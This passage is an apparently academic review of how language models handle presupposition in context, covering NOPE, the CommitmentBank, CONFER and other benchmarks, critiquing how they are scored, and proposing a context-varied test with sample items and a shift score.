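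The written reasoning of a smaller Japanese model, LLM-jp-4-8B-Thinking, suggests how such errors arise. For a sentence meaning "Even Taro submitted a report", the model wrote that the sentence "does not specify whether others did or not". For "Perhaps only Ichiro came as a customer", it treated "perhaps" as removing the presupposition that Ichiro came. English readers do not always infer the presupposition of "only" in a similar context either. In the re-test of IMPPRES, it projected from under "might" in just 70% of human answers.

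Mikami and Yanaka also turned 45 of the *mo* items into ordinary questions. After "Taro also submitted a report", the question was whether anyone other than Taro had submitted one. GPT-5.2 gave the expected "yes" only 9% of the time, while the older Llama 3.1 70B did so 84% of the time. A general weakness in Japanese probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-5.2 was accurate on the other items. It may have avoided stating anything that the text didn't say outright.

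Some models did much better when the prompt included solved examples. Swallow 3.1 70B, a version of Llama with extra training on Japanese, went from 70.3% to 97.6% overall accuracy when Mikami and Yanaka showed it a solved item that differed from the test item only in its content words. Even if all its remaining errors were on presupposition items, it got at least 87% of those right, up from 26%. But the solved item had the same label as the test item, so the model could have copied the answer. With three examples, one for each label, Swallow reached 81.5%, and GPT-5.2 stayed at about 85%. These scores don't show whether the stronger models OpenAI has released since GPT-5.2 have the same difficulty.

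## Tests that give language models a context

A model can read a whole passage and still base its answer on the last sentence alone. If that sentence is usually enough, a good score doesn't show whether the earlier sentences influenced the model's answers. This problem affects the first tests on real passages. Later researchers removed the context to see what changed, or wrote contexts that deny the presupposition.

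### Early results on real passages

The earliest results come from the CommitmentBank, whose readers rated speakers' certainty on a scale from 3 to −3. *Do you know that Florence is packed with visitors?* (Jiang and de Marneffe, 2019) compared these ratings with the output of several neural networks and of a system that follows hand-written rules about verbs and negation. On the full collection, the rule-based system's correlation with the ratings was 0.41, and no network's correlation was above 0.24.

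Some of the systems' errors had little to do with context, because the best-known clue was in the sentence itself. One speaker says, "I never believed I could wish anyone dead but last night changed all that." Readers gave this an average of 1.56, so they thought the speaker could wish someone dead. Another says, "I don't believe that people should be allowed to carry guns in their vehicle," which averaged −2.64. The rule-based system gave both a 3.

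Jiang and de Marneffe's *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference* (2019) turned the collection into an NLI test. The premise is the whole passage, and the hypothesis is the clause after the verb. The test includes only the 556 passages on which at least 80% of the readers agreed. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine how many of the items with a given label a model finds and how often it is right when it uses that label.

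| | F1 |
|---|---|
| BERT trained on MultiNLI | 66.7 |
| Five simple rules | 71.3 |
| BERT trained on the CommitmentBank | 81.2 |
| BERT trained on MultiNLI, then the CommitmentBank | 85.3 |
| People | 95.8 |

The five rules never use the preceding sentences. One labels every passage that has a factive verb as "entailment", and another labels every passage that has "I don't think", "I don't know" or "I don't believe" as "contradiction". The five rules still did better than BERT trained on MultiNLI. The best version of BERT scored 89.4 on the 203 test passages where the rules gave the right answer, but 68.5 on the other 47.

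One passage that BERT got wrong can't be judged from its last sentence alone. The speaker says that nobody realized he wasn't human and that people pretend he is someone called Franz Kafka. He adds, "Maybe they really thought I was Franz Kafka." Readers understood that he is not Kafka, while BERT and the rules both predicted "entailment". The context doesn't cancel a presupposition here, because the verb is "think", which doesn't presuppose that what follows it is true.

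Later models have nearly solved this version of the test. HyperAI's *Natural Language Inference On Commitmentbank*, a table of published results, lists several models with accuracies from 97.6% to 100%, compared with 91.2% for the best version of BERT. These models must get all or nearly all passages like the one about Kafka right. However, the test leaves out every passage on which readers disagreed much, and those are the passages where a context is most likely to have weakened an inference without removing it.

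#### Items that lose the inference in NOPE

NOPE covers more triggers, and Parrish and colleagues reported results separately for passages where the inference survived negation and passages where it didn't. They tested RoBERTa and DeBERTa after training them on four collections of NLI data. The table shows the percentage of the models' answers that matched the readers' majority label.

| Effect of negation on readers' labels | RoBERTa, plain | RoBERTa, negated | DeBERTa, plain | DeBERTa, negated |
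|---|---|---|---|---|
| The inference survived | 89.9 | 89.2 | 90.8 | 88.6 |
| The inference was lost | 80.6 | 32.7 | 81.8 | 32.1 |
| The inference appeared only under negation | 35.1 | 68.4 | 38.9 | 68.9 |

Both models mostly answered "entailment" whether or not readers did. A model that always gave this answer would score 100% on the negated sentences in the top row and 0% on those in the middle row, and the actual scores are closer to that than to high scores on both. Accuracy dropped only a little when Parrish and colleagues changed a detail in the hypothesis, such as the number of sides a town has, so the models weren't simply counting shared words.

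The 32.7% is not simply a score for recognizing cancelled presuppositions. Judging from the published percentages, roughly a third of the items in the middle row have clause-embedding verbs, a group that includes non-factive verbs such as "think". Many of the others may be weakened inferences rather than cancelled ones. Parrish and colleagues say that the models may have ignored the negation or missed the effect of the context. Running the models without the context would have helped to decide between these explanations, but they didn't do this.

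### Removing the context from real passages

Atwell and colleagues did make this comparison, with six newer models that can answer from instructions alone. For NOPE, they asked the models whether the presupposition was true, false or unclear, given the text and the model's background knowledge. For the CommitmentBank, they asked for a rating from −3 to 3. Each model saw the trigger sentence with and without the sentences before it. They also tried each prompt with three solved examples.

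The NOPE scores below are macro F1 scores, which average the F1 for the three labels so that a rare label counts as much as a common one. Since most of NOPE's labels are "entailment", a model that always chose that label would score roughly 0.3. The CommitmentBank scores are rank correlations, where 1 means the model put the passages in the same order as the readers did. Each cell gives the score without context, then with it.

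| Model | NOPE, basic prompt | NOPE, with examples | CommitmentBank, basic prompt | CommitmentBank, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.489 → 0.467 | 0.427 → 0.425 | 0.70 → 0.76 | 0.76 → 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2 | 0.303 → 0.325 | 0.366 → 0.351 | 0.35 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.44 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.439 → 0.435 | 0.453 → 0.453 | 0.71 → 0.76 | 0.78 → 0.79 |
| Mistral | 0.416 → 0.420 | 0.451 → 0.441 | 0.46 → 0.49 | 0.63 → 0.67 |
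| Mixtral | 0.443 → 0.458 | 0.489 → 0.518 | 0.69 → 0.60 | 0.70 → 0.65 |
| Phi 4 | 0.444 → 0.488 | 0.503 → 0.511 | 0.64 → 0.70 | 0.71 → 0.75 |

On NOPE, context helped four of the six models with the basic prompt and two with the prompt that included examples, but most of the changes were tiny. On the CommitmentBank, context helped five of the six with either prompt, and the gains were larger.

The difference between the two collections makes sense. Few of NOPE's contexts were written for negated sentences, so contexts that cancel a presupposition are probably rare. In the CommitmentBank, the context often determines what the last sentence is about. For example, a reader can't judge "I didn't know it did that" without knowing what "it" did. Context may therefore have improved the models' results by clarifying what the speaker meant, rather than by showing what the speaker was taking for granted.

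The comparison also favours context because the human raters always read the whole passage. A model given only the last sentence might give the same answer as a person shown only that sentence, but still lose marks because the raters, who had read the rest, answered differently.

Readers tended to disagree with one another on the passages where Llama 3.1's rating was furthest from their average. One passage reads, "She wished she could say she was sorry now". When asked whether the speaker was certain that she was sorry, nine readers gave ratings from −3 to 3, averaging 0.89. The model gave a 3, as did two of the readers.

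#### Clefts and the choice of score

Parrish and colleagues found that RoBERTa and DeBERTa did best on clefts, "both" and words like "before", and worst on implicatives and clause-embedding verbs. Atwell and colleagues report nearly the opposite. With context and examples, their models often scored highest on clause-embedding verbs, and they did poorly on clefts.

Differences in scoring may explain most of this reversal. Parrish and colleagues measured accuracy, which rewards a model for always answering "entailment" when nearly every label is "entailment". Macro F1 penalizes this because it gives each of the three labels equal weight. If 91% of the labels for clefts are "entailment" and a model answers "true" every time, its F1 is about 0.95 for that label and 0 for the other two, for an average of about 0.32. Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 both scored 0.317 on clefts. They could have got this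 score by drawing the expected inference from every cleft, so it is little evidence that they don't understand clefts.

All six models agreed less with readers on passages with factive verbs than on the rest, but this result also calls for caution. Readers' ratings for factive verbs are mostly high, and when ratings are close together, small errors are enough to put the passages in the wrong order.

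#### Changing "someone" to "a man" or "a woman"

Atwell and colleagues also found that, on the CommitmentBank, models usually agreed more with readers when the verb's subject was male. With context and examples, for instance, Mixtral's correlation was 0.72 for male subjects and 0.45 for female ones. But the gap was less consistent than they suggest. With the basic prompt and no context, Phi 4 did slightly better on female subjects, and Llama 3.1 did equally well on both. The passages about men and women also differ in other ways.

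In a more controlled comparison, Atwell and colleagues took the sentences from MegaVeridicality, in which "someone" thinks or forgets that "a particular thing happened". They changed only the subject and gave the sentences to GPT-3.

| Subject | Accuracy | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Someone | 36.5% | 0.43 |
| A man | 30.4% | 0.14 |
| A woman | 28.1% | 0.10 |

Most of the drop comes from replacing "someone" with "a man". Changing "a man" to "a woman" makes only a small further difference, so the result is stronger evidence of general sensitivity to wording than of gender bias. People rated only the sentences with "someone", and their answers might also have shifted a little with a different subject. But there is no obvious reason why the subject's sex should affect whether the thing happened. If such a change can move a model's answers this much, a small difference between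 scores with and without context is not good evidence that the model used the context properly.

### Contexts that deny the presupposition

Real passages rarely contain a clear denial, so Wörgötter and colleagues wrote their own contexts. A supporting context was a sentence such as "There is a world where unicorns were real." The cancelling context replaced "real" with "fictional". A sentence like "Every unicorn hit the ball" followed the context, as a plain statement, as a question, in an if-clause or with "might". The hypothesis was always that there was at least one of the fictional beings named, such as a unicorn, dragon or vampire. The "neutral" condition had no preceding text, so it tests sentences in isolation.

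They tested DeBERTa, already trained on NLI data, and two newer models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They gave the newer models instructions, with and without solved examples, and also trained versions of them on NLI data. The table shows the average probability the models gave to "entailment". Where it shows a range, the range covers the four kinds of sentence.

| Model | No context | Supporting context | Cancelling context |
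|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | Baseline | Slightly higher, except in questions | 0.03 to 0.09 for plain statements and "might", higher for the rest |
| Llama, instructions only | About the same as with support | 0.85 to 0.88 | 0.04 to 0.19 |
| Gemma, instructions only | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.90 to 1.00 | 0.30 to 0.77 |
| Gemma, with examples | 0.45 to 0.90 | Varied between runs | 0.15 to 0.36 |
| Llama, trained on NLI | Baseline | Slightly higher | 0.10 to 0.23 |
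| Gemma, trained on NLI | Baseline | No clear change | 0.15 to 0.34 |

These probabilities are useful for comparing conditions, but they don't measure how often a model would be right. The effect of the cancelling context is too large to be noise. Llama gave "entailment" a high probability when the sentence appeared alone and a very low one when it came right after a statement that unicorns were fictional. The supporting context added little, since the models mostly treated the beings as real without it.

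#### Did the models use the sentence in the middle?

The cancelling context had its strongest effect on plain statements and sentences with "might". For plain statements, theories of presupposition predict the opposite. A plain statement normally entails what it presupposes, so context should affect it least.

A simpler explanation is that the models compared the context with the hypothesis. "Unicorns were fictional" appears to conflict with "There was at least one unicorn", whatever comes between them. A model could give the expected answer without using the trigger sentence. Wörgötter and colleagues didn't test the models on the context and hypothesis alone, so they can't rule this out.

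The comparison can't fully explain the results, because the same context affected sentences differently. The context lowered the probability of "entailment" less in if-clauses and questions, and it weakened the inference less with "every", "both" and "the" than with "some", "many" and "few". So the middle sentence had some influence, but this doesn't show that the models treated its presupposition as linguists expect.

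People might also conclude that there was no unicorn. Someone who reads that unicorns were fictional and then that a unicorn hit the ball may take the second sentence to describe a story. Another reader might notice that the context mentions only "a world" where unicorns were fictional, which leaves other worlds open. Wörgötter and colleagues collected no human judgments, but they say they looked for patterns on which all theories agree and expect people to show the same ones. That reasonably defends some of their predictions, but not those about plain statements, where the models' behaviour goes against the theories.

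#### Problems with the control items

Before the main tests, Wörgötter and colleagues checked whether the models could handle the four kinds of sentence. "The unicorns might hit the ball" should leave open whether they hit it, so the right label for "The unicorns hit the ball" is "neutral". The same goes for "The unicorns did not hit the ball". They expected the reader of an if-clause like "If the unicorns had hit the ball" to conclude that the unicorns hadn't.

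| Accuracy on control items | Plain statement | If-clause | "Might" | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 100% | 69.8% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama, instructions only | 100% | 1.3% | 6.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemma, instructions only | 100% | 32.5% | 8.5% | 0% |
| Llama, trained on NLI | 100% | 100% | 95.0% | 62.4% |
| Gemma, trained on NLI | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 67.1% |

Wörgötter and colleagues attribute the low scores to the models' habit of labelling every hypothesis that contains "not" as a contradiction. They therefore used only positive hypotheses when analysing these models' main results. But half of the control hypotheses were positive. If the models had failed only on the negative ones, their accuracy would have been about 50%, but it was close to zero. Gemma got every question wrong, including those with a positive hypothesis.

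The models given only instructions thus seem to have treated "Did the unicorns hit the ball?" much like "The unicorns hit the ball". A model that ignores the question form will infer that there were unicorns even if it has not learned how presuppositions project. The results for the models trained on NLI data are more informative, although even these models got about a third of the control questions wrong.

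In an earlier experiment without context, the trained models and DeBERTa answered "entailment" more often for plain statements and if-clauses than for questions and "might". DeBERTa gave that answer 87% of the time for both plain statements and if-clauses, 75% for "might" and 72% for questions. Because the NLI training data contained no examples of this kind, Wörgötter and colleagues conclude that the models already had some sensitivity to presupposition and that the training made it more consistent.

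Their average scores also mix different kinds of inference. "The unicorn hit the ball" presupposes that there was a unicorn. "Some unicorns hit the ball" and "Two unicorns hit the ball" only entail that there were unicorns, and "No unicorn hit the ball" may neither presuppose nor entail it. Half of the ten words they tested, including "some", "two" and "no", don't carry the presupposition that "the" does.

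The study left out explicit negation altogether, because a sentence like "All unicorns did not hit the ball" can mean either that not all of them hit it or that none did. This is a good reason to leave out negated sentences with "all", but the ambiguity doesn't arise in the same way with "the". So even the study with the clearest cancelling contexts doesn't test a sentence like "Chet didn't finish law school".

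### When the if-clause supplies the context

The first half of a sentence can act as context for the second. "If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter to the party" doesn't suggest that Guy has a daughter, although "his daughter" normally would. The if-clause limits the rest of the sentence to the case in which he has one.

Conditionals are harder to explain when the if-clause is unrelated to the presupposition. On a theory like Heim's, the hearer considers the second half only in the worlds where the if-clause is true. The theory therefore predicts that "If Theo hates sonnets, so does his wife" presupposes only that if Theo hates sonnets, he has a wife. But people who hear the sentence conclude that Theo has a wife, whatever he thinks of sonnets. Linguists call this mismatch the proviso problem and have not agreed on a solution.

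The weaker, conditional presupposition may be right for the earlier example of Jack, who will bring his wetsuit if he is a scuba diver. One proposal is that hearers compare two probabilities:

> Pr(*p* | *c*) and Pr(*p* | *A*, *c*)

Here *p* is the presupposition, *c* is what the hearer already knows and *A* is the if-clause. Learning that Jack dives makes it much more likely that he has a wetsuit, so the hearer need only assume that he has one if he dives. Learning that Theo hates sonnets doesn't make it more likely that he has a wife, so the hearer concludes that he has one whether or not he hates sonnets.

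#### Sentences sorted by what the if-clause says

*Let's CONFER* introduced 18,000 sentence pairs built around this problem. Two linguists wrote prompts for GPT-3.5, which produced conditionals with "again" or a possessive in the second half. The sentences fall into five types according to how the if-clause relates to the presupposition. A linguist labelled the pairs, and a second person who checked a fifth of them agreed almost every time.

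The table shows how often three models gave the expected label for some of the types with a possessive. RoBERTa was trained on MultiNLI, while GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B were given only instructions.

| If-clause | Example | RoBERTa | GPT-4o | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the presupposition | If Guy has a daughter, he'll bring his daughter. | 49% | 66% | 75% |
| Makes it likely | If John is a scuba diver, he'll bring his wetsuit. | 71% | 52% | 41% |
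| Is unrelated to it | If John flies to Toronto, his sister will pick him up. | 85% | 54% | 12% |

The typical expected label is "neutral" for the daughter case and "entailment" for the sister case. RoBERTa therefore predicted entailment too often, while Llama almost never predicted it. Each model may just have favored one label, so these results don't establish that RoBERTa handles the sister case better or that Llama handles the daughter case better.

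The strict wording of the instructions probably made Llama and GPT-4o more likely to answer "neutral", since John might not have a sister. RoBERTa was trained on data that used the looser standard, so the comparison partly measures which standard each model used.

*Let's CONFER* tests the newer models with and without "prior context", but this means solved examples in the prompt, not earlier sentences in a conversation. With examples, GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 64% to 66%, and Llama's fell from 52% to 39%. The study thus shows how models respond to information inside a conditional, but not how they respond to a preceding remark.

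#### Changing one half of the conditional

*Do Language Models Know Theo Has a Wife?* altered 900 of these pairs to make about 8,500. Every pair has one label for what a person would conclude, usually "entailment", and another for what a theory like Heim's predicts, which is always "neutral". RoBERTa and DeBERTa matched the human labels on all the original pairs and therefore matched the theoretical labels on none, since the two labels differ on these pairs. Van der Sandt's theory, unlike Heim's, gives the human answer directly, because the hearer normally adds the wife to the main box.

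"If Nadia attends the conference, she'll never watch *Star Wars* again" suggests that Nadia has seen *Star Wars*. The altered version replaces the film with *Titanic*, so that conclusion no longer follows. Without further training, the models recognized only 24% to 52% of such changes. After training on CONFER, all four models got less than 4% of the altered sentences with "again" right. Their answers depended on the form of the sentence rather than its content, as BERT's did in the test with new names.

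Another set of changes altered only the if-clause. Whether Sarah attends a conference or a film festival, "she'll never watch Star Wars again" suggests that she has watched it before. Three of the models got more than 80% of these right before training on CONFER. Afterwards, Llama 3.2 1B got 47% right and the others less than 15%. The researchers think the training data taught the models a false rule. In CONFER, examples with an if-clause closely related to the phrase with "again" are often labelled "neutral", because the if-clause already establishes that the person has done the activity. A film festival is related to *Star Wars* too, but attending one doesn't mean Sarah has seen the film.

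The researchers also estimated how much each word affected a model's answer. On conditionals with a changed structure, RoBERTa gave the trigger phrase 11 to 17 times the weight of an average word, while DeBERTa gave it less than average. Both got at least 99% of the answers right, so models can apparently score high while using the sentence in quite different ways. Extra training can also raise the score on one set of sentences by teaching a rule that fails on the next.

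### A background remark that cancels nothing

Azin and colleagues tested their four models and their human participants with and without a neutral remark, for example that Jack, the scuba diver, is from Ottawa. The remark lowered 11 of the models' 12 average ratings, usually by less than half a point on the scale from 0 to 7. Llama 3.1 8B changed most, and its average for irrelevant if-clauses, such as liking coffee, fell from 5.17 to 4.30. The remark also made three models' ratings of individual sentences somewhat more like people's. Qwen's correlation with human ratings rose from 0.25 to 0.38 and Llama's from 0.21 to 0.30. Gemini showed no significant correlation without the remark but reached 0.26 with it, and GPT-5 showed none in either condition.

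The instructions may instead have caused these changes, since they changed along with the remark. In the version with context, readers had to imagine a game in which someone draws a card with a person's name on it and says something they know about that person. The card's other detail only identified the person. The version without context had no game. Both the human participants and the models received these different instructions. A reader told that the speaker knows Jack might judge the wetsuit differently even if the card didn't mention Ottawa.

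#### Did context improve the models' reasoning?

In Azin and colleagues' table of results, the total checklist score that Claude Haiku gave to the explanations fell for all four models when context was added. Llama's score fell by 14 points for accuracy and 8 for presupposition, and Qwen's fell by 14 and 15. This contradicts their text, where they write that context generally improved the scores, with notable gains for Llama and Qwen on both.

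The fall in the totals is also misleading, because the checklist used with context had an extra category for how well the explanation used the context, and the models scored only 12% to 30% on it. The table below compares the reported change with a simple average of the changes in the four categories that both versions of the checklist share.

| Model | Change in total score | Average change in the shared categories |
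|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −11.8 | −4.9 |
| GPT-5 | −7.5 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −7.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −11.8 | −6.9 |

On this comparison, GPT-5 barely changed, and the others got somewhat worse. Coherence, which includes whether the rating fits the explanation, was the only category in which all four improved. Even the smaller declines are uncertain, because Claude Haiku agreed with human graders on only 79% of the checklist items they both answered, while the human graders agreed with each other on 89%.

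## Whether isolated-sentence tests misjudge language models

Many tests of presupposition give a language model a single sentence and compare its answer with a fixed label. There is a short argument that the resulting score is hard to interpret:

1. Whether a presupposition projects depends partly on what came before the sentence.
2. A reader who sees nothing before the sentence has to assume a context in order to answer.
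3. The gold label is right under some of these assumptions and wrong under others.
4. The score therefore depends both on what the model knows about the trigger and on whether it assumes the same context as the person who chose the label.

The argument holds if the model's answer would be correct after some remarks and incorrect after others, whether or not the model imagines a scene as a person might.

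The claim most open to doubt is that a test sentence's label is correct only under some assumptions about its context. The argument is much stronger for some triggers than for others. With "both", almost any context a reader could plausibly assume leads to the same answer, so a wrong answer is probably a mistake about "both". With "stop" or "finish", it is easy to think of a conversation in which the presupposition disappears. Human readers also disagree about some isolated sentences, such as "The man did not hurt others seriously".

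### Two invented models

Suppose researchers test two models on 100 isolated sentences with negation, and the gold labels mark every presupposition as projecting. Model A always infers the presupposition and scores 100%. Model B answers "neutral" on ten items and scores 90%.

The researchers then put a context before each sentence. Half of the contexts support the presupposition and half cancel it. Model A still infers the presupposition every time, while model B gets 90% of each half right.

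| Items | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 isolated sentences | 100 right | 90 right |
| 50 with a supporting context | 50 right | 45 right |
| 50 with a cancelling context | 0 right | 45 right |
| Total with a context | 50% | 90% |

A scores higher on the isolated sentences, and B scores much higher on the passages. Both results are accurate, but only the passage results show that A doesn't use the context.

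If B gave its ten "neutral" answers because it had assumed an unusual context, a supporting context should have raised its score to nearly 100%. The score stayed at 90%, so B probably makes mistakes on about one item in ten, and the isolated test measured that weakness correctly.

Which model is better in practice depends on how often contexts cancel presuppositions. If *c* is the share of contexts that do, A scores 1 − *c* and B scores 0.9, so B is ahead only when *c* is above 10%. In NOPE, negation removed the inference from about 2% of sentences with words like "before" and 21% of those with change-of-state verbs. If all of these were cancellations, A would do better on "before" and B on the verbs. In some of these sentences the inference was only weakened, so the true cancellation rates are probably lower.

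### How a score can mislead

When nearly every presupposition in a test projects, a model can score well by defaulting to "entailment". Parrish and colleagues warned of this risk in their own collection. RoBERTa and DeBERTa did well on it overall but were right on only 39% of the items that readers had labelled "neutral".

A test can also penalise a justified "neutral" answer, such as one based on a strict reading of "Chet didn't finish law school". The model's answer for "Chet finished law school" can help to distinguish this from a mistake. If that answer is also "neutral", the model has probably failed to connect finishing with attending. If it is "entailment", the model has made that connection but may still not have learned that the inference normally survives negation. The researcher could then ask what experimenters usually ask people, whether the speaker seems certain that Chet attended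 law school, because even a strict reader can say yes to that.

Adding context can also change how models rank, as it did with the two invented models. Atwell and colleagues tested six models on NOPE, and the best model depended on whether the prompt included the context. With the basic prompt, Llama 3.1 came first without context and Phi 4 came first with it. When the prompt included solved examples, Phi 4 came first without context and Mixtral came first with it. The winning margins were only 0.007 to 0.045 on a scale from 0 to 1, so some of these changes may be noise.

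An apparent difference between triggers may come from the contexts that readers assume. "Tom didn't win the marathon" suggests that Tom ran in it. "Tom didn't win the lottery" suggests much less strongly that he bought a ticket, because people often say such things to explain why somebody still has to go to work. The trigger is the same, but the second sentence brings to mind a conversation in which it doesn't matter whether Tom took part. If a benchmark happened to use lotteries for "win" and smoking for "stop", a model could seem to understand "stop" better when it had only responded to the subject matter. Using many different contents for each trigger reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since some verbs go with a narrow range of situations.

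### Missing context in other evaluations

Researchers have found similar problems in tests unrelated to presupposition. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) studied questions such as "Is coffee good for you?", where the best answer depends on who is asking. They had GPT-4o classify 3,580 questions from five language model evaluation datasets. It classified 76% as open-ended and 18% as lacking essential information, and a question could fall into both groups.

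The researchers added follow-up questions with answers to 1,881 questions that needed more context. For example, one addition might establish that the person asking about coffee has high blood pressure. Judges then compared answers from two models and chose the better one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each model won with human judges. The rest were ties.

| Who saw the context | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemma 2 27B | Jamba 1.5 Large |
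|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 40% | 49% | 39% | 54% |
| Judges only | 41% | 51% | 37% | 50% |
| Judges and models | 53% | 33% | 49% | 34% |

In both pairs, the human judges changed their preference only when the models had also seen the context. Showing the context to the judges alone made little difference. Preferences changed because the models could use the context to write different answers, and some adapted better than others. Human judges preferred Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Llama 3.1 405B regardless of who saw the context.

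Each human percentage rests on at most 100 comparisons, so Gemini's early lead over GPT-4o could be due to chance. The same reversal appeared when language models acted as judges, with Gemini winning 53% to 39% when nobody saw the context and GPT-4o winning 68% to 32% when everyone did. The reversal that human judges produced for Gemma and Jamba did not appear with the model judges, since Gemma won in both cases.

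Context also made human judges agree with each other more, by about 3 to 9 percentage points, though the increase was statistically significant in only one comparison. This fits the idea that judges who are given no context each assume one of their own.

Malaviya and colleagues also examined which people GPT-4o's answers suited when it had no information about who was asking. Another model rated the answers as best suited to young and middle-aged people with middle or high incomes from Western cultures, though its ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with human ones. A similar method might show which context a model defaults to when it is given an isolated trigger sentence. Researchers would show people the model's answer and ask which of several preceding remarks would make it correct.

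The comparison with presupposition is limited because a question about coffee could come from anyone, while most readers easily reach an interpretation of "Chet didn't finish law school". Missing context should therefore be less of a problem in a test of presupposition.

*Do Pre-Trained Language Models Detect and Understand Semantic Underspecification?* (2024) examines a case closer to presupposition. "Danny looked at Andrei with a telescope" leaves open who had the telescope. A model that treats the sentence as open should assign about equal probability to "That is, Danny had a telescope" and "That is, Andrei had a telescope" as the next sentence. The researchers compared such sentences with others that do settle the matter. They expected the models to favor one continuation less strongly when the sentence was open, but found no significant difference of this kind for any model.

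They also note that people can have a more frequent "default reading" of an ambiguous sentence, so a model that prefers one continuation isn't necessarily wrong. Only human ratings of the same sentences can settle whether it is, and tests of presupposition need such ratings too.

### In defence of single sentences

People often read sentences with almost no context, for example in headlines or search results. A model that misses the usual interpretation there misses something most readers understand. Chemla and Bott (2012) found in two experiments that people were faster to reach the global interpretation, on which the presupposition projects, than the local one. This is a good reason to treat projection as a real default and to test for it, but it doesn't justify labeling every isolated sentence "entailment". Where readers are divided, the default is weak, and the label should reflect that.

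The default also provides a baseline. If a model answers "neutral" after a remark that cancels the presupposition, its answer to the sentence alone shows whether the remark had any effect.

Single sentences also give researchers more control. Kabbara and Cheung could replace the names in thousands of short premises without changing anything else, which is how they discovered that BERT often ignored who owned what. This would be much harder in a passage from a novel, where other sentences may depend on the same names. A test on single sentences can therefore be more useful than a broader test if it measures its narrow ability more accurately.

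Another defence of isolated-sentence tests is that contexts rarely cancel presuppositions. For most of the triggers in NOPE, the inference usually survives negation, and model A would do well on those passages. But the few exceptions matter in a test of whether a model understands presupposition, because they distinguish a model that does from one that draws the inference out of habit. Exceptions may also be more common in conversation than in NOPE, where most contexts precede plain statements.

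The most serious objection to adding context is that it gives models new shortcuts. In the unicorn passages by Wörgötter and colleagues, a model could answer without using the trigger sentence. Even irrelevant context may affect results by making the text longer. *Negation* (2025), a study of pairs of texts that differ in a negation, found that the length and explicitness of the premise affect how reliably models handle the negation. If adding two sentences changes a model's score, the reason may therefore be unrelated to presupposition. A poorly designed test with context could be worse than a good test on isolated sentences.

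### A better test

A test can vary the context and still keep most of the control that single sentences offer. It should combine every context with every trigger, in both a plain and a negated sentence. The contexts should never state or deny the hypothesis, or a model could answer from the context alone.

The sample items below follow this plan. The first uses "stop" and begins:

> The council is listing everyone who has stopped taking the bus to work. A clerk asks whether Priya belongs on the list.

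One of three remarks comes next, and then a sentence with "stop". The hypothesis is always "Priya used to take the bus to work."

| Remark | "She has stopped taking the bus to work." | "She hasn't stopped taking the bus to work." |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting: Priya knows every driver on the route. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Neutral: Priya works in the accounts department. | Entailment | Entailment, by default |
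| Cancelling: Priya lives in the flat above her office. | Entailment | Contradiction, or neutral for a cautious reader |

The remark about the flat suggests that Priya doesn't take the bus to work now, but it leaves open whether she used to. If she has stopped, she must have taken it before. Adding "not" reverses that conclusion, because if she doesn't take the bus now and hasn't stopped taking it, she can't have taken it before.

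This design rules out several shortcuts. A model that ignores the remark gives the same answer throughout the last column and gets at least one wrong. A model that ignores the negation gives the same answer twice in the bottom row, where the answers should differ. A model that skips the sentence with "stop" and compares only the remark with the hypothesis makes the same mistake.

The item for "both" has the same structure. It begins:

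> A landlord with flats of every size is listing the tenants who have painted both of their bedrooms. He asks whether Tom belongs on the list.

The hypothesis is "Tom's flat has two bedrooms."

| Remark | "He has painted both bedrooms." | "He hasn't painted both bedrooms." |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting: Tom shares his flat with a lodger. | Entailment | Entailment |
| Neutral: Tom's flat looks out on the park. | Entailment | Entailment |
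| Unfavourable: Tom has painted every room in his flat. | Entailment | Entailment, but the passage sounds odd |

If Tom has painted every room but hasn't painted both bedrooms, a reader could conclude that there aren't two bedrooms, by the same reasoning as in Priya's case. But if "both" is a hard trigger, most readers will still assume that there are two bedrooms and find the passage contradictory. The researcher should therefore also ask people how natural each passage sounds.

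Parrish and colleagues used "both" and clefts similarly, to check their rating task, because they expected readers to accept these presuppositions consistently. In this test, "both" would also show whether a model responds to context too readily. "Both" is a better choice than the cleft because NOPE's readers sometimes rejected the inference from clefts.

The opening lines of each item give the speaker a reason to use the negated sentence, but they may also affect the presupposition. When someone asks whether Priya has stopped taking the bus, her past becomes relevant to the question, as Jane's did in the pencil conversation. The presupposition may therefore be weak even after a neutral remark. The opening can't explain differences between the rows, since it is the same in every row. The researcher should still test each sentence on its own as well, to find out how much the opening matters.

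#### Human ratings of the same items

The labels in these tables are predictions. The real test should replace them with ratings from people, and each rated version should be exactly what the models see. Azin and colleagues have shown that this is practical for their conditionals. Some raters should see only the opening and the remark. If they already think that Priya never took the bus, the remark is too strong. The same check would show whether the remarks for "stop" and "both" are equally strong, as they must be for a fair comparison between triggers.

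#### Scoring the change in the answers

Accuracy isn't a good measure even for this test. Counting "contradiction" as the correct answer in the one uncertain cell for "stop", a model that always answers "entailment" gets 11 of the 12 cells right. A more informative score measures how far the context changes the answers. Let E be the probability that a model gives to "entailment", or the share of people who choose it:

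> Shift = (E after support − E after cancellation, negated) − (E after support − E after cancellation, plain)

The first bracket measures how much the remark changes the answer when the sentence contains "not". The second measures the same change for the plain sentence, which should be small because the plain sentence entails what it presupposes. Subtracting the second from the first removes any direct effect of the remark on the hypothesis. The table applies the formula to invented figures for "stop".

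| | Support, negated | Cancellation, negated | Support, plain | Cancellation, plain | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.95 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| Always infers the presupposition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Compares only the remark and the hypothesis | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Uses the whole passage | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

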